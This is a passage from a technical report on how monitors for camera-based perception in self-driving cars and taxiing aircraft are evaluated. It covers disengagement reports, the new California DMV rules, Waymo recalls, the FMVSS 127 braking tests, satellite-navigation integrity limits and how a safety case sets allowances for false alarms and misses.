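A proof of no missed alarms also doesn't mean the monitor detects every hazard. In the example, 10% of cars leaving a dry stretch are already off the road at the first icy reading, when the correct monitor raises no alarm. Under the proof's definition, these aren't missed alarms because the risk is below the threshold, but they are misses if the monitor is meant to detect cars leaving the road. Designers can get earlier alarms by defining risk as the probability of reaching a dangerous state within the next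 few steps, as the benchmarks do.

### Do simulated failures recur with real sensors?

A network may fail on simulated images because of how the simulator draws them, so simulated tests can give a different picture of its reliability than real-world tests. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) addresses this by combining search with a generative adversarial network that makes the simulated images more realistic. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) extends the approach to cases where the simulator can't supply the correct answers. More realistic images make a failure more credible, but the generator may also add or remove the detail that causes the failure, so it still needs checking with a real camera.

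The evidence on monitors is mixed and mostly indirect. Keser and colleagues' best monitor detected artificial rain far more reliably than real rain, and SelfOracle's design did much worse on a real rover than in a simulator. RAPT, which was trained in simulation, worked fairly well on a real robot, but its joint and body sensor readings are probably easier to simulate accurately than camera images. None of these studies took individual misses from a search and repeated them with real sensors.

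Failures with a clear physical cause are the easiest to check. Torfah and colleagues' search pointed to shadows and skid marks, which both exist on real runways, so a team could photograph a runway on a clear afternoon and see whether the network makes the same errors. The monitor's rule about afternoons may still not transfer to a runway that points in another direction, where the shadow could enter the picture in the morning instead.

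The check should include scenarios in which the monitor detected the hazard in simulation. Suppose a team recreates 20 simulated misses and 20 simulated detections on a test track. If 12 of the misses recur, the search is a useful source of test cases. But if the monitor also misses 5 of the 20 hazards it had detected in simulation, then simulation leaves out some real misses as well as producing some false ones, and a miss rate calculated from simulation alone could be far too low.

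## What can disengagement reports and fallback logs reveal?

Records from real roads can reveal individual false alarms and misses, but no public record has enough information to calculate either rate for a monitor. The best-known records, California's disengagement reports, counted the times a person took control of a self-driving car during testing. A company can make better estimates from its private logs, but only if its staff also review periods without alarms.

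### What disengagement reports counted

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report these takeovers every year. According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. The reports gave the location and circumstances of each takeover but left out simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, and all driving under commercial permits. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

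One reason is that the definition left room for interpretation. The California DMV's descriptions of it differ. Its 2026 announcement refers to takeovers because of "a technology failure or other concern", while its *Final Statement of Reasons* refers to any deactivation of the self-driving mode, including routine and precautionary ones.

Suppose two companies each have 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles. One reports them all, which gives 1,000 miles per disengagement. The other reruns each takeover in simulation and reports only the five that would have ended in a crash, which gives 20,000. The current rules require companies to report system failures regardless of the simulation results. The DMV probably included this requirement because some companies had been filtering their reports this way.

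Even with a uniform definition, miles per disengagement would not measure a monitor's false alarms. Suppose two cars each drive 100,000 miles in 4,000 hours, with 20 takeovers:

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after a false alarm | 18 | 0 |
| Takeovers after a correct alarm | 2 | 0 |
| Takeovers in a hazard without an alarm | 0 | 20 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 5,000 |
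| False alarms per 1,000 hours | 4.5 | 0 |
| Hazards missed | 0 of 2 | 20 of 20 |

Two cars can have the same disengagement rate even if one car's monitor raises too many alarms and the other's is useless. The rate would fall if a company moved its tests to easier roads or told its drivers to wait longer before taking over. False alarms that only slow the car would not affect the rate.

### The rules that apply now

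The California DMV dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It announced the replacement rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers testing, and a companion article covers commercial use. In the table, a Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while Level 4 and 5 cars do not need one.

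| Report | Where it applies | What companies must report |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | Testing with a driver; commercial Level 3 cars | A person takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilization | Driverless testing; commercial Level 4 and 5 cars | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and a person has to retrieve or drive it |
| Hard braking | Testing only | The car loses at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more |
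| Crash | Testing and commercial use | Any crash that the company must report to the federal regulator, NHTSA |
| Distance | Testing and commercial use | Miles driven in self-driving mode |

Except for crash reports, these reports are monthly for testing and quarterly for commercial use. The new testing reports start 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be August 26, 2026 if they took effect on the day of the announcement. The new rules don't change the separate requirements that robotaxi companies must meet from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Inside Global Tech.

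The hard-braking report comes closest to a public log of false alarms. For each event, the company must give the type of object that triggered the braking, and one option is "no recognized object". But if a network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the report will list a pedestrian. The threshold also excludes many needless slowdowns, such as a loss of 15 miles per hour in two seconds, which is only about 3.4 metres per second squared. The rule does not cover commercial robotaxi service, where a driverless fleet may do most of its driving.

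The other two event reports are also narrow. It is unclear whether a network that works as designed but overlooks a pedestrian has malfunctioned. An immobilization report applies only when a person moves the car, so it would have covered fewer than 4% of the long stops during San Francisco's blackout.

### Crash reports, recalls and company logs

Other records contain different parts of the evidence:

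| Record | False alarms it can reveal | Misses it can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Those that led to a crash | Those that led to a crash | Errors without a crash |
| Recall documents | Repeated ones that amount to a safety defect | Repeated ones that amount to a safety defect | How often the system worked |
| Remote-assistance records | Requests that proved unnecessary | Few, because the car has to ask for help first | Hazards the car didn't recognise |
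| Logs of automatic stops | All those that caused a stop | None without a separate search | Periods without an alarm |

Crash reports can lead investigators to detailed evidence. California requires self-driving cars to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and companies must keep it for three years. The DMV can request the distances and speeds of nearby objects, the driving system's commands, and camera footage marked with the objects the car was tracking. These records would often show whether the perception system had detected the obstacle. The DMV's examples of what it can request do not include a monitor's scores or alarms, but it can also request other technical information.

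If a monitor is meant to detect real hazards, remote-assistance records can help identify its false alarms. A request was probably a false alarm if an operator looked at the scene and told the car to proceed, though operators can approve requests too readily. California's rules require companies to describe what triggers a request and how long answers take, but not to regularly report the number of requests.

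A log of automatic stops is the most useful of these records for evaluating a monitor, provided it also includes the monitor's score at every moment, the threshold, the software version and the chosen fallback. With continuous scores, a team can find when the monitor nearly raised an alarm and check whether a lower threshold would have detected a hazard it missed.

### Sorting the entries

Suppose the company's target condition is a position error above the limit in its safety argument, and a separate instrument records the car's true position:

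| Log entry | Position error | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor stops the car in heavy spray | Above the limit | Correct alarm |
| The monitor stops the car under a bridge | Within the limit | False alarm |
| The driver steers away from a kerb, with no alarm | Above the limit | Miss |
| The driver brakes for a wobbling cyclist, with no alarm | Within the limit | Neither |

A takeover without an alarm isn't always a miss. In the last entry, the driver may have been right to brake, but the position estimate was sound.

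If the target condition is an unsafe action by the car, reviewers have to judge the scene and the action together. Adejumo and colleagues give the example of a fire hose across the road, where the car should stop rather than drive on. A company could use their video-based monitor to sort recordings automatically.

On computer-generated clips, one version detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react, so it would be better at finding false alarms in a log than misses. It also flagged 16 of 125 normal clips. At that rate, it would produce about 92,000 false flags in 1,000 hours of normal driving cut into five-second clips, far too many for people to check.

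### What a takeover hides

When the target condition is an upcoming hazard, a takeover removes the evidence needed to classify it. Once the driver acts, nobody can observe whether the car would have corrected itself or whether the monitor would have raised an alarm later but still in time.

Suppose a monitor raises a timely alarm in 60 hazards, and drivers take over 50 more times before any alarm. Ten of these takeovers involved no hazard. In 25, the monitor would have raised a timely alarm if the driver had waited, and in the other 15, it would have missed the hazard. The true miss rate is 15 out of 100 hazards, or 15%. Counting all 50 takeovers as misses gives 50 out of 110, or 45%, and leaving them all out gives 0%.

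### Replaying the event without the driver

Engineers can estimate the missing outcome by replaying the event in a simulator:

1. Rebuild the road, the traffic and the car's motion from the recording.
2. Start the replay shortly before the takeover and leave out the driver's action.
3. Run the replay with and without the fallback, as in other closed-loop tests, and record any hazard and the time of any alarm.
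4. Vary the uncertain details, such as how other people react, and report the range of results.

The replay becomes less reliable as it departs from the recording. If the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared, after two seconds the real car is 12 metres behind the replayed one, and the recorded images no longer show what the replayed car would see. The simulator has to generate new images, and the perception error that alarmed the driver may not occur in them.

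Other road users' behavior is also hard to replay. A pedestrian who stepped back when the real car braked might have kept walking if it hadn't braked. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian in 30 of 100 replays if the pedestrian keeps walking, but in only 2 if the pedestrian stops. The estimated collision rate then depends mostly on an assumption about the pedestrian. A company that reports only the second figure could make its car look much safer.

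A team can test its simulator on stretches of driving where nobody took over, by starting a replay at a random moment and comparing it with what really happened. This tests the simulator well on ordinary driving but less well on hazards, because drivers usually take over before a hazard fully develops.

### Why reviewing only alarms hides misses

A company might review every alarm and nothing else, because alarms are few and easy to find. It can then count false alarms accurately but learns almost nothing about misses. Medical researchers face the same problem, called verification bias, when only patients who test positive get a follow-up exam.

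Suppose a monitor raises 200 alarms in a month and reviewers find that 20 are correct. Its precision is 10%. If they stop there, the monitor seems to have detected all 20 known hazards. Instead, they also review a random 1% of the silent time and find one missed hazard. Since they checked one hundredth of that time, the best estimate is 100 misses in total:

detection rate = 20 / (20 + 100) ≈ 17%

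This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single miss. The exact 95% interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, which corresponds to between 2.5 and 557 misses in the whole month. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 90%.

A larger audit narrows the interval. If the reviewers checked 10% of the silent time and found ten misses, the estimate would still be 17%, but the interval would run from about 10% to 29%.

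Reviewers can also search the most suspicious silent periods first, such as those with a driver takeover, hard braking or a disagreement between sensors. Suppose these make up 2% of the silent time, and a full review of them finds 80 misses. The reviewers then check a random 1% of the remaining time and find none. The monitor detected 20 of at least 100 hazards, so its detection rate can't be above 20%, and the lower end of the interval is about 4%. The reviewers have ruled out that the monitor is good with roughly 3% of the work of a full review. They still need the random sample because a search of suspicious periods can't find hazards that left no trace in the takeovers, braking or sensors.

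### Takeovers as labels

Driver takeovers are convenient labels for training or testing a monitor, because they are common and need no reviewers. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well software can predict them. The dataset contains 205 hours of everyday driving by 173 people, recorded with devices made for openpilot, an open-source system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The benchmark uses 162 of these hours, with 1,793 takeovers. At each moment, a model receives the last five seconds of data, such as road video, cabin video and the car's speed, and predicts whether the driver will take over within three seconds.

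With thresholds set to allow one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers, counting each takeover once. But it could use the driver's pedal and steering inputs, so it was often detecting a takeover that had already begun. When Wang and colleagues withheld those inputs and ended each five-second window at least one second before the driver acted, the models caught at most 2% of takeovers at the same false-alarm rate.

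The test of early prediction had only 92 takeovers, so 2% is about two takeovers. But overall scores on a second set of 160 were also close to chance, and larger models and windows of up to 60 seconds didn't help much. Wang and colleagues conclude that the remaining data contain little sign of a coming takeover, and suggest measuring the driver's gaze or physiology.

Openpilot's own predictions of when it would disengage had an average precision of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for random scores and 0.77 for the researchers' model on the same recordings. The researchers' model had access to the driver's inputs, which may explain much of its advantage over openpilot, and the comparison covers only five test routes.

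The 98% miss rate in these results is for takeovers, not perception failures. Drivers began 92.5% of the takeovers, and there were about 11 for every hour of recording, so many were presumably routine, such as taking over before a turn. A monitor that raised no alarm before a routine takeover would be right, but this benchmark would count it as a miss. The benchmark would also have no label for a perception failure that the driver didn't notice, because there would be no takeover. To use takeovers as evidence about perception, a team would first have to find out why each one happened.

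### Flooded roads

Recalls give some public evidence of conditions that driverless cars handled badly, but a monitor did not necessarily miss those conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo then restricted its service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covers up to 3,791 vehicles, and a permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

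If the target condition is possible deep water, the car detected it correctly but failed afterwards, because slowing down was not enough. Counting this event as a perception miss would therefore point engineers to the wrong component. The public documents do not show clearly whether a separate monitor detected the water, how confident the system was, or how often Waymo's cars had stopped safely at other floods.

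### Construction zones on freeways

The evidence of missed conditions is stronger for freeway construction zones, though still ambiguous. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why Waymo's cars might enter these zones and drive through them at speed: failing to recognise the zone "and/or" wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a perception miss, but in the second case the car may have recognised the zone and made a bad decision.

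The problem continued after Waymo took corrective action. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another car appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. Effective November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that repeated entries into active construction zones posed an imminent hazard, and that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo then paused its freeway service nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

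The DMV's order does not establish why the cars failed. The DMV can act before anyone knows the cause, because its rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if a company's operations continue until an investigation is complete. The public record doesn't show whether a monitor was checking for closures, whether it raised an alarm, or whether a remote operator advised the cars.

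The three cars on Route 101 met the same closure and were probably running the same software, so they count as roughly one independent event. Outside readers could calculate a miss rate only if Waymo published how many separate closures its cars had met and in how many a monitor had raised a timely alarm.

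## What do safety standards and regulators ask of monitors?

Most current standards and regulations require developers to detect unsafe conditions in operation but let them decide how many false alarms and misses are acceptable. The US rule on automatic emergency braking also includes a separate test for needless braking. Satellite navigation standards go furthest, setting separate numerical limits for missed faults and false alerts.

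### The documents and their legal force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the US standards body UL and the engineering association SAE International write voluntary standards. These become legally binding only if a law, regulator or contract refers to them. EUROCAE writes European aviation standards, and EASA is the European Union's aviation safety agency. FMVSS 127 is a US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard.

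| Document | Edition or status | Legal force | Full text | Limit on false alarms or misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Voluntary | Sold, with a free summary | None; the developer sets criteria |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Voluntary | Free to view online | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | Voluntary | Sold, with a free summary | None |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2, 2024 | Guidance | Free | None |
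| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, November 2025 | None yet | Free | None |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Still a draft in November 2025 | None yet | Sold once published | Not settled |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, open to objections until January 2027 | Binding, once adopted, on countries that apply it | Free | None |
| FMVSS 127 | Final rule, 2024 | Binding in the US from September 2029 | Free | A braking limit in two scenarios, but no rate |

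### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even when no component is broken, such as when a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian at dusk. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, and keep looking for new ones after the cars go on sale.

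According to ISO's summary, the standard provides a framework for an argument, with guidance on design, testing and operation. The developer chooses the acceptance criteria. A 2019 forerunner included an illustrative example of how to set and validate an acceptable false-alarm rate for automatic emergency braking.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar reasoning to components that use AI. A PAS is a provisional specification that ISO must confirm, revise or withdraw after a few years. ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument, supported by evidence from data collection through to operation, that errors in the component's output don't create an unreasonable risk for the vehicle. Runtime monitoring is one of the safety measures a developer can use.

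UL 4600 centers on the safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence linked by a structured chain of arguments. The developer starts with safety requirements for the whole machine, works out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard, and then sets requirements for each component.

UL 4600 has the developer choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims, and expressly sets no pass/fail criteria of its own. An indicator might be the share of perception faults that raise no timely alarm. If it crosses its threshold, the developer has to reconsider the claim. Hodge and colleagues recommend that a machine log any violation that would invalidate its safety case, and that developers decide in advance how to respond to alarms and correct their causes. A monitor's log therefore records when the machine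 used its fallback and also helps test the safety argument.

### Aviation guidance

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. An aircraft that taxied with no pilot supervising it would be too autonomous to fall within its scope. The paper calls for systems to check that their inputs stay within the operational design domain and their outputs within the expected performance limits, and to give a warning if they don't. Applicants must also document their data and training, and show how well the model works on unseen data.

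Aviation sets numerical limits for whole systems. On large airliners, a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a network failed dangerously once in 1,000 flight hours and only a monitor could prevent the accident, the monitor could miss no more than one failure in a million, a rate far too low to demonstrate by testing alone.

In November 2025, EASA proposed in NPA 2025-07 to turn its guidance into detailed specifications and accepted ways of complying with them. It planned a second proposal to apply these to particular areas of aviation. The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is meant to give developers a process for building and certifying aviation products that use machine learning, but it was still a draft in November 2025. Such a process standard specifies what a developer should do and record, and does not normally set an error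 rate.

Developers can still set their own limit on false alarms. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to derive an operational design domain from recorded conditions. The software scores how close new conditions are to the recorded ones and treats those with low scores as outside the domain. The developer determines the cut-off by choosing a "false-exclusion budget", the share of acceptable conditions they are willing to reject. With a budget of 1%, about one acceptable condition in 100 would cause a false alarm. The method also keeps every recorded unacceptable condition outside the domain, but this doesn't limit misses in unrecorded conditions.

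Christensen and colleagues left neural-network detectors out of their method because a learned detector would need its own training, safety assurance and operational design domain. Any developer who uses one network to monitor another has the same problem.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

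Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30 gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them do.

Under the UN regulation and global technical regulation on automated driving systems, manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They do so through a safety management system and a safety case, which an authority or assessor reviews. The drafting group's co-chair said the regulations depend more on these and on in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

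The performance requirements are similarly general. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Manufacturers must also describe the weather and lighting in which the system is designed to work. A monitor could help a car meet these requirements, but the rules don't limit how often the monitor may be wrong.

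Manufacturers have to report cases in which a car fails to reach a low-risk state when it needs to, but according to an SAE note listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they don't have to report a car that reaches this state in an unsafe place. A false alarm that stopped a car in a fast lane might therefore not have to be reported under this requirement. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

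*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for the whole vehicle, but doesn't divide that limit between the driving system and any monitor.

### A test for needless braking

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (FMVSS 127) sets requirements for automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. Most of its tests check for misses. For example, a car must stop by itself before hitting a stationary vehicle at any test speed from 10 to 80 kilometres per hour, and at up to 100 with some braking by the driver. The rule has similar tests for pedestrians, some in darkness.

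Two further tests look for false alarms, both in daylight at 80 kilometres per hour:

| Scenario | What the car meets | Why it might brake |
|---|---|---|
| Steel trench plate | A plate 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, lying flat in its path | A large metal object can look like an obstacle to radar |
| Pass-through | Two stationary vehicles, one on each side of its path, with 4.5 metres between their nearest front wheels | The car is heading towards a gap between two obstacles |

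Testers run each scenario with and without the driver braking. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.45 m/s²) or more to the deceleration that the driver's braking alone would produce.

The test allows gentler needless braking. A car that braked at 0.24 g for three seconds would lose about 25 km/h (16 mph), which is within the range that Tesla drivers typically reported. The test is also a poor measure of how often a system brakes needlessly. A car that did so in 10% of such runs would still have a 66% chance of passing one run of each of the four versions.

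The test conditions leave out many likely causes of false alarms. The road is dry, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain or fog. Testers don't drive towards or away from a low sun, or under bridges or signs. A pass therefore shows that the system can cope with two known problems in good conditions.

The rule also requires the braking system to monitor itself continuously for malfunctions, including poor performance caused by a blocked sensor, and to warn the driver with a light. The rule sets no limit on how often this monitor may miss a blocked sensor or give a false warning.

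### How carmakers balance misses and false alarms

Several manufacturers told the regulator that the high test speeds would cause more false alarms. At higher speeds, a car has to start braking when the obstacle is farther away and harder to identify. Porsche and Volkswagen warned of more premature or unnecessary braking in real traffic. Ford said that harsh braking from high speeds could lead to rear-end collisions, but provided no data.

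In the final rule, NHTSA (2024) replied that a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid had avoided every collision with stopped and slower vehicles at the proposed speeds. The agency expected other manufacturers, given time, to match this while keeping false alarms down. The Corolla's results don't measure how often it braked needlessly on the road.

NHTSA also observed that manufacturers mainly limit false alarms by making their systems less sensitive at high speeds, where the existing UN braking rule is less strict. This suggests they adjust their thresholds to fit the tests. A strict test for misses with no equally strict test for false alarms could therefore lead to more needless braking.

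Most manufacturers must comply with the rule from September 1, 2029, but on November 24, 2026, the regulator proposed moving this date to September 1, 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. Preliminary tests had shown that 2025 cars still had difficulty avoiding collisions at high speeds and in poor light. The regulator also proposed a procedure for checking the malfunction warning and asked the public for data on needless braking.

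Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The rule also faced a challenge in a federal appeals court in early 2026 (Hulshof, 2026, *FMVSS 127*).

### How satellite navigation divides its allowance

Like a perception monitor, a satellite-navigation receiver in an aircraft has no true value to compare its estimate with, but it can check its measurements against each other. It needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and the time, and it usually receives more. If one satellite sends a faulty signal, the measurements no longer agree.

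Navigation engineers describe how well a navigation service performs by its integrity, continuity and availability. Integrity concerns the risk that the position error exceeds an alert limit without a timely warning. Continuity is the probability that the service lasts through an operation that has already begun, so a false alert reduces continuity. Availability is the share of time that the service meets its requirements.

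For a basic approach to an airport without vertical guidance, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a horizontal alert limit of 556 metres. The pilot must get a warning within 10 seconds. The probability of a larger error without a timely warning may be no more than 1 in 10 million per hour. The standard for receivers, RTCA's DO-229, turns this into limits for the monitor. RTCA sells the standard, but the main figures are widely published:

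1. Each satellite develops a serious fault about once in 100,000 hours. With about ten satellites in view, the receiver meets a fault about once in 10,000 hours.
2. To keep undetected faults to 1 in 10 million per hour, the monitor may miss one fault in 1,000.
3. The separate allowance for false alerts is one in 100,000 hours.
4. The designers assumed that errors stay similar for about two minutes, which gives 30 independent samples an hour. The monitor may therefore raise a false alert in one sample in 3 million.

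The two-minute figure dates from when the US deliberately added errors to its satellite signals, a practice it ended in 2000. Even here, the limit per sample depends on an assumption about how errors cluster.

The two limits determine how large a fault the monitor can reliably detect. With five satellites, the receiver has one spare measurement, so it can reduce the disagreement to a single number. If that number follows a bell curve when there is no fault, the false-alert limit requires a threshold of 5.1 standard deviations. To cross that threshold 99.9% of the time, a fault has to shift the number by 8.2 standard deviations, which is 3.1 more than the threshold.

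Suppose the standard deviation is 10 metres and each metre of disagreement can correspond to 3 metres of position error. The monitor protects against errors above 8.2 × 10 × 3, or about 246 metres, which is well within the alert limit. If the satellites are badly placed and the factor is 7, the result is about 574 metres. This exceeds the limit, so the receiver has to report that it can't guarantee the position, even if nothing is wrong.

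### Does this work for learned perception?

The same division is possible for the taxiing aircraft. A team could set the risk of an unprotected perception fault per run, divide it by the measured fault rate to get the permitted miss rate, and set a separate limit for needless stops. The difficulty is in justifying the numbers:

| What the method needs | Satellite receiver | Camera network |
|---|---|---|
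| A known fault rate | Decades of records for similar satellites | Changes with the weather, the airport and each retraining |
| A known distribution of normal errors | Well studied, and close enough to a bell curve for a cautious estimate | Depends on the scene and may have rare, very large errors |
| Independent measurements | Separate satellites, which rarely fail together | The monitor often uses the same image as the network |
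| A way to know when the monitor is weak | The receiver calculates it from the satellites' positions | No established equivalent |

The shape of the error distribution matters most at the low false-alert rates that such standards require. Suppose errors in normal operation follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but produces more extreme values than a Gaussian. With the same standard deviation, a threshold of 5.1 standard deviations would cause a false alert in about 0.12% of samples, roughly 3,600 times the allowance. At 30 samples an hour, that is one false alert every 27 hours instead of every 100,000. Meeting the allowance would require a threshold of about 28 standard deviations, and the monitor would then miss much larger faults.

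Navigation engineers deal with unusual errors by assuming a bell curve wide enough to cover them. This works if past errors are a good guide to future ones. A perception network may make small errors in 10,000 clear-weather runs and large ones in the first heavy rain, so a curve fitted to the clear runs would be too narrow.

Sinha and colleagues' calibration method could replace the bell curve in setting a limit on misses, because it only ranks scores from faulty runs. But it doesn't supply the fault rate needed to calculate that limit.

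### One row of a safety case

A safety case for the taxiing aircraft would contain many claims. Here is what one of them might look like, with invented test results:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System requirement | At most one run in 1,000 has a perception fault without a timely alarm |
| Claim about the monitor | It misses fewer than 5% of perception faults |
| Definition of a fault | A distance error above 1.3 metres or a heading error above 7 degrees |
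| Definition of a miss | No alarm by the first step with a fault |
| Test | 10,000 new runs at the intended airport, with the true position recorded |
| Measured misses | 0 of 80 runs with a fault; 95% upper limit 3.7% |
| Measured false alarms | 50 of 9,920 runs without a fault (0.5%) |
| Assumptions | The 80 faults are independent; faults in service are of the same kinds; the network and monitor stay the same |

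The claim supports the system requirement. Faults occurred in 0.8% of runs, so a monitor that missed 5% of them would leave about one run in 2,500 unprotected.

A reviewer should then check how much the result depends on its assumptions. For example, if the 80 faults came from only 20 storms, and the monitor either worked or failed throughout each storm, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 14%, and the claim would fail.

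The claim is even more sensitive to the second assumption. Suppose the tests included no low sun, and the monitor misses every fault that low sun causes. The claim then holds only if these faults make up less than about 1.4% of the faults in service. The team therefore needs either tests in low sun or a rule that the aircraft doesn't taxi towards a low sun.

The row also needs a check in service. The operator could keep recording the true position on some aircraft and count the monitor's misses. UL 4600 would call this count a safety performance indicator. One miss in the first 20 faults would not contradict the claim, since a monitor with a 5% miss rate has a 64% chance of at least one. Four misses would be strong evidence against it, because that monitor would have only a 1.6% chance of four or more.

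### Numerical targets or safety arguments?

The best reason for numerical targets is that outsiders can check them. A developer who writes a safety case chooses its claims, tests and evidence, and may look mainly for support for what it already believes. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared the actual safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork.

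Numbers also show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. A developer who reports only a low miss rate may have achieved it with frequent needless stops. Separate limits on the two error rates, as in satellite navigation, prevent this.

Supporters of safety arguments can reply that the right limit depends on the machine. A limit of one false alarm an hour would be lax for a car that stops in a fast lane and strict for a robot that pauses in an empty warehouse. Developers could also meet a limit by choosing easy test conditions or a favorable way of counting. A fixed test leaves out hazards its designers didn't foresee, while a safety case requires the developer to look for them. These are good reasons for the UN not to set one limit for all automated vehicles.

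The reasons for leaving numbers out of a standard apply less strongly to the safety case itself. A regulator could require each developer to state the target condition, the counting rule, and the false-alarm and miss rates with their confidence limits, without setting the values. The reviewer could then ask whether those values suit the fallback and the place where the machine will operate.

A common limit on false alarms is more realistic where the hazard and the response are much the same for every manufacturer, as in emergency braking. For example, a regulator could allow one needless hard braking event per 100,000 kilometres. Track tests couldn't verify compliance, but a large fleet drives that far many times a day. Manufacturers would have to record each event with enough sensor data for someone else to judge whether the braking was needed.
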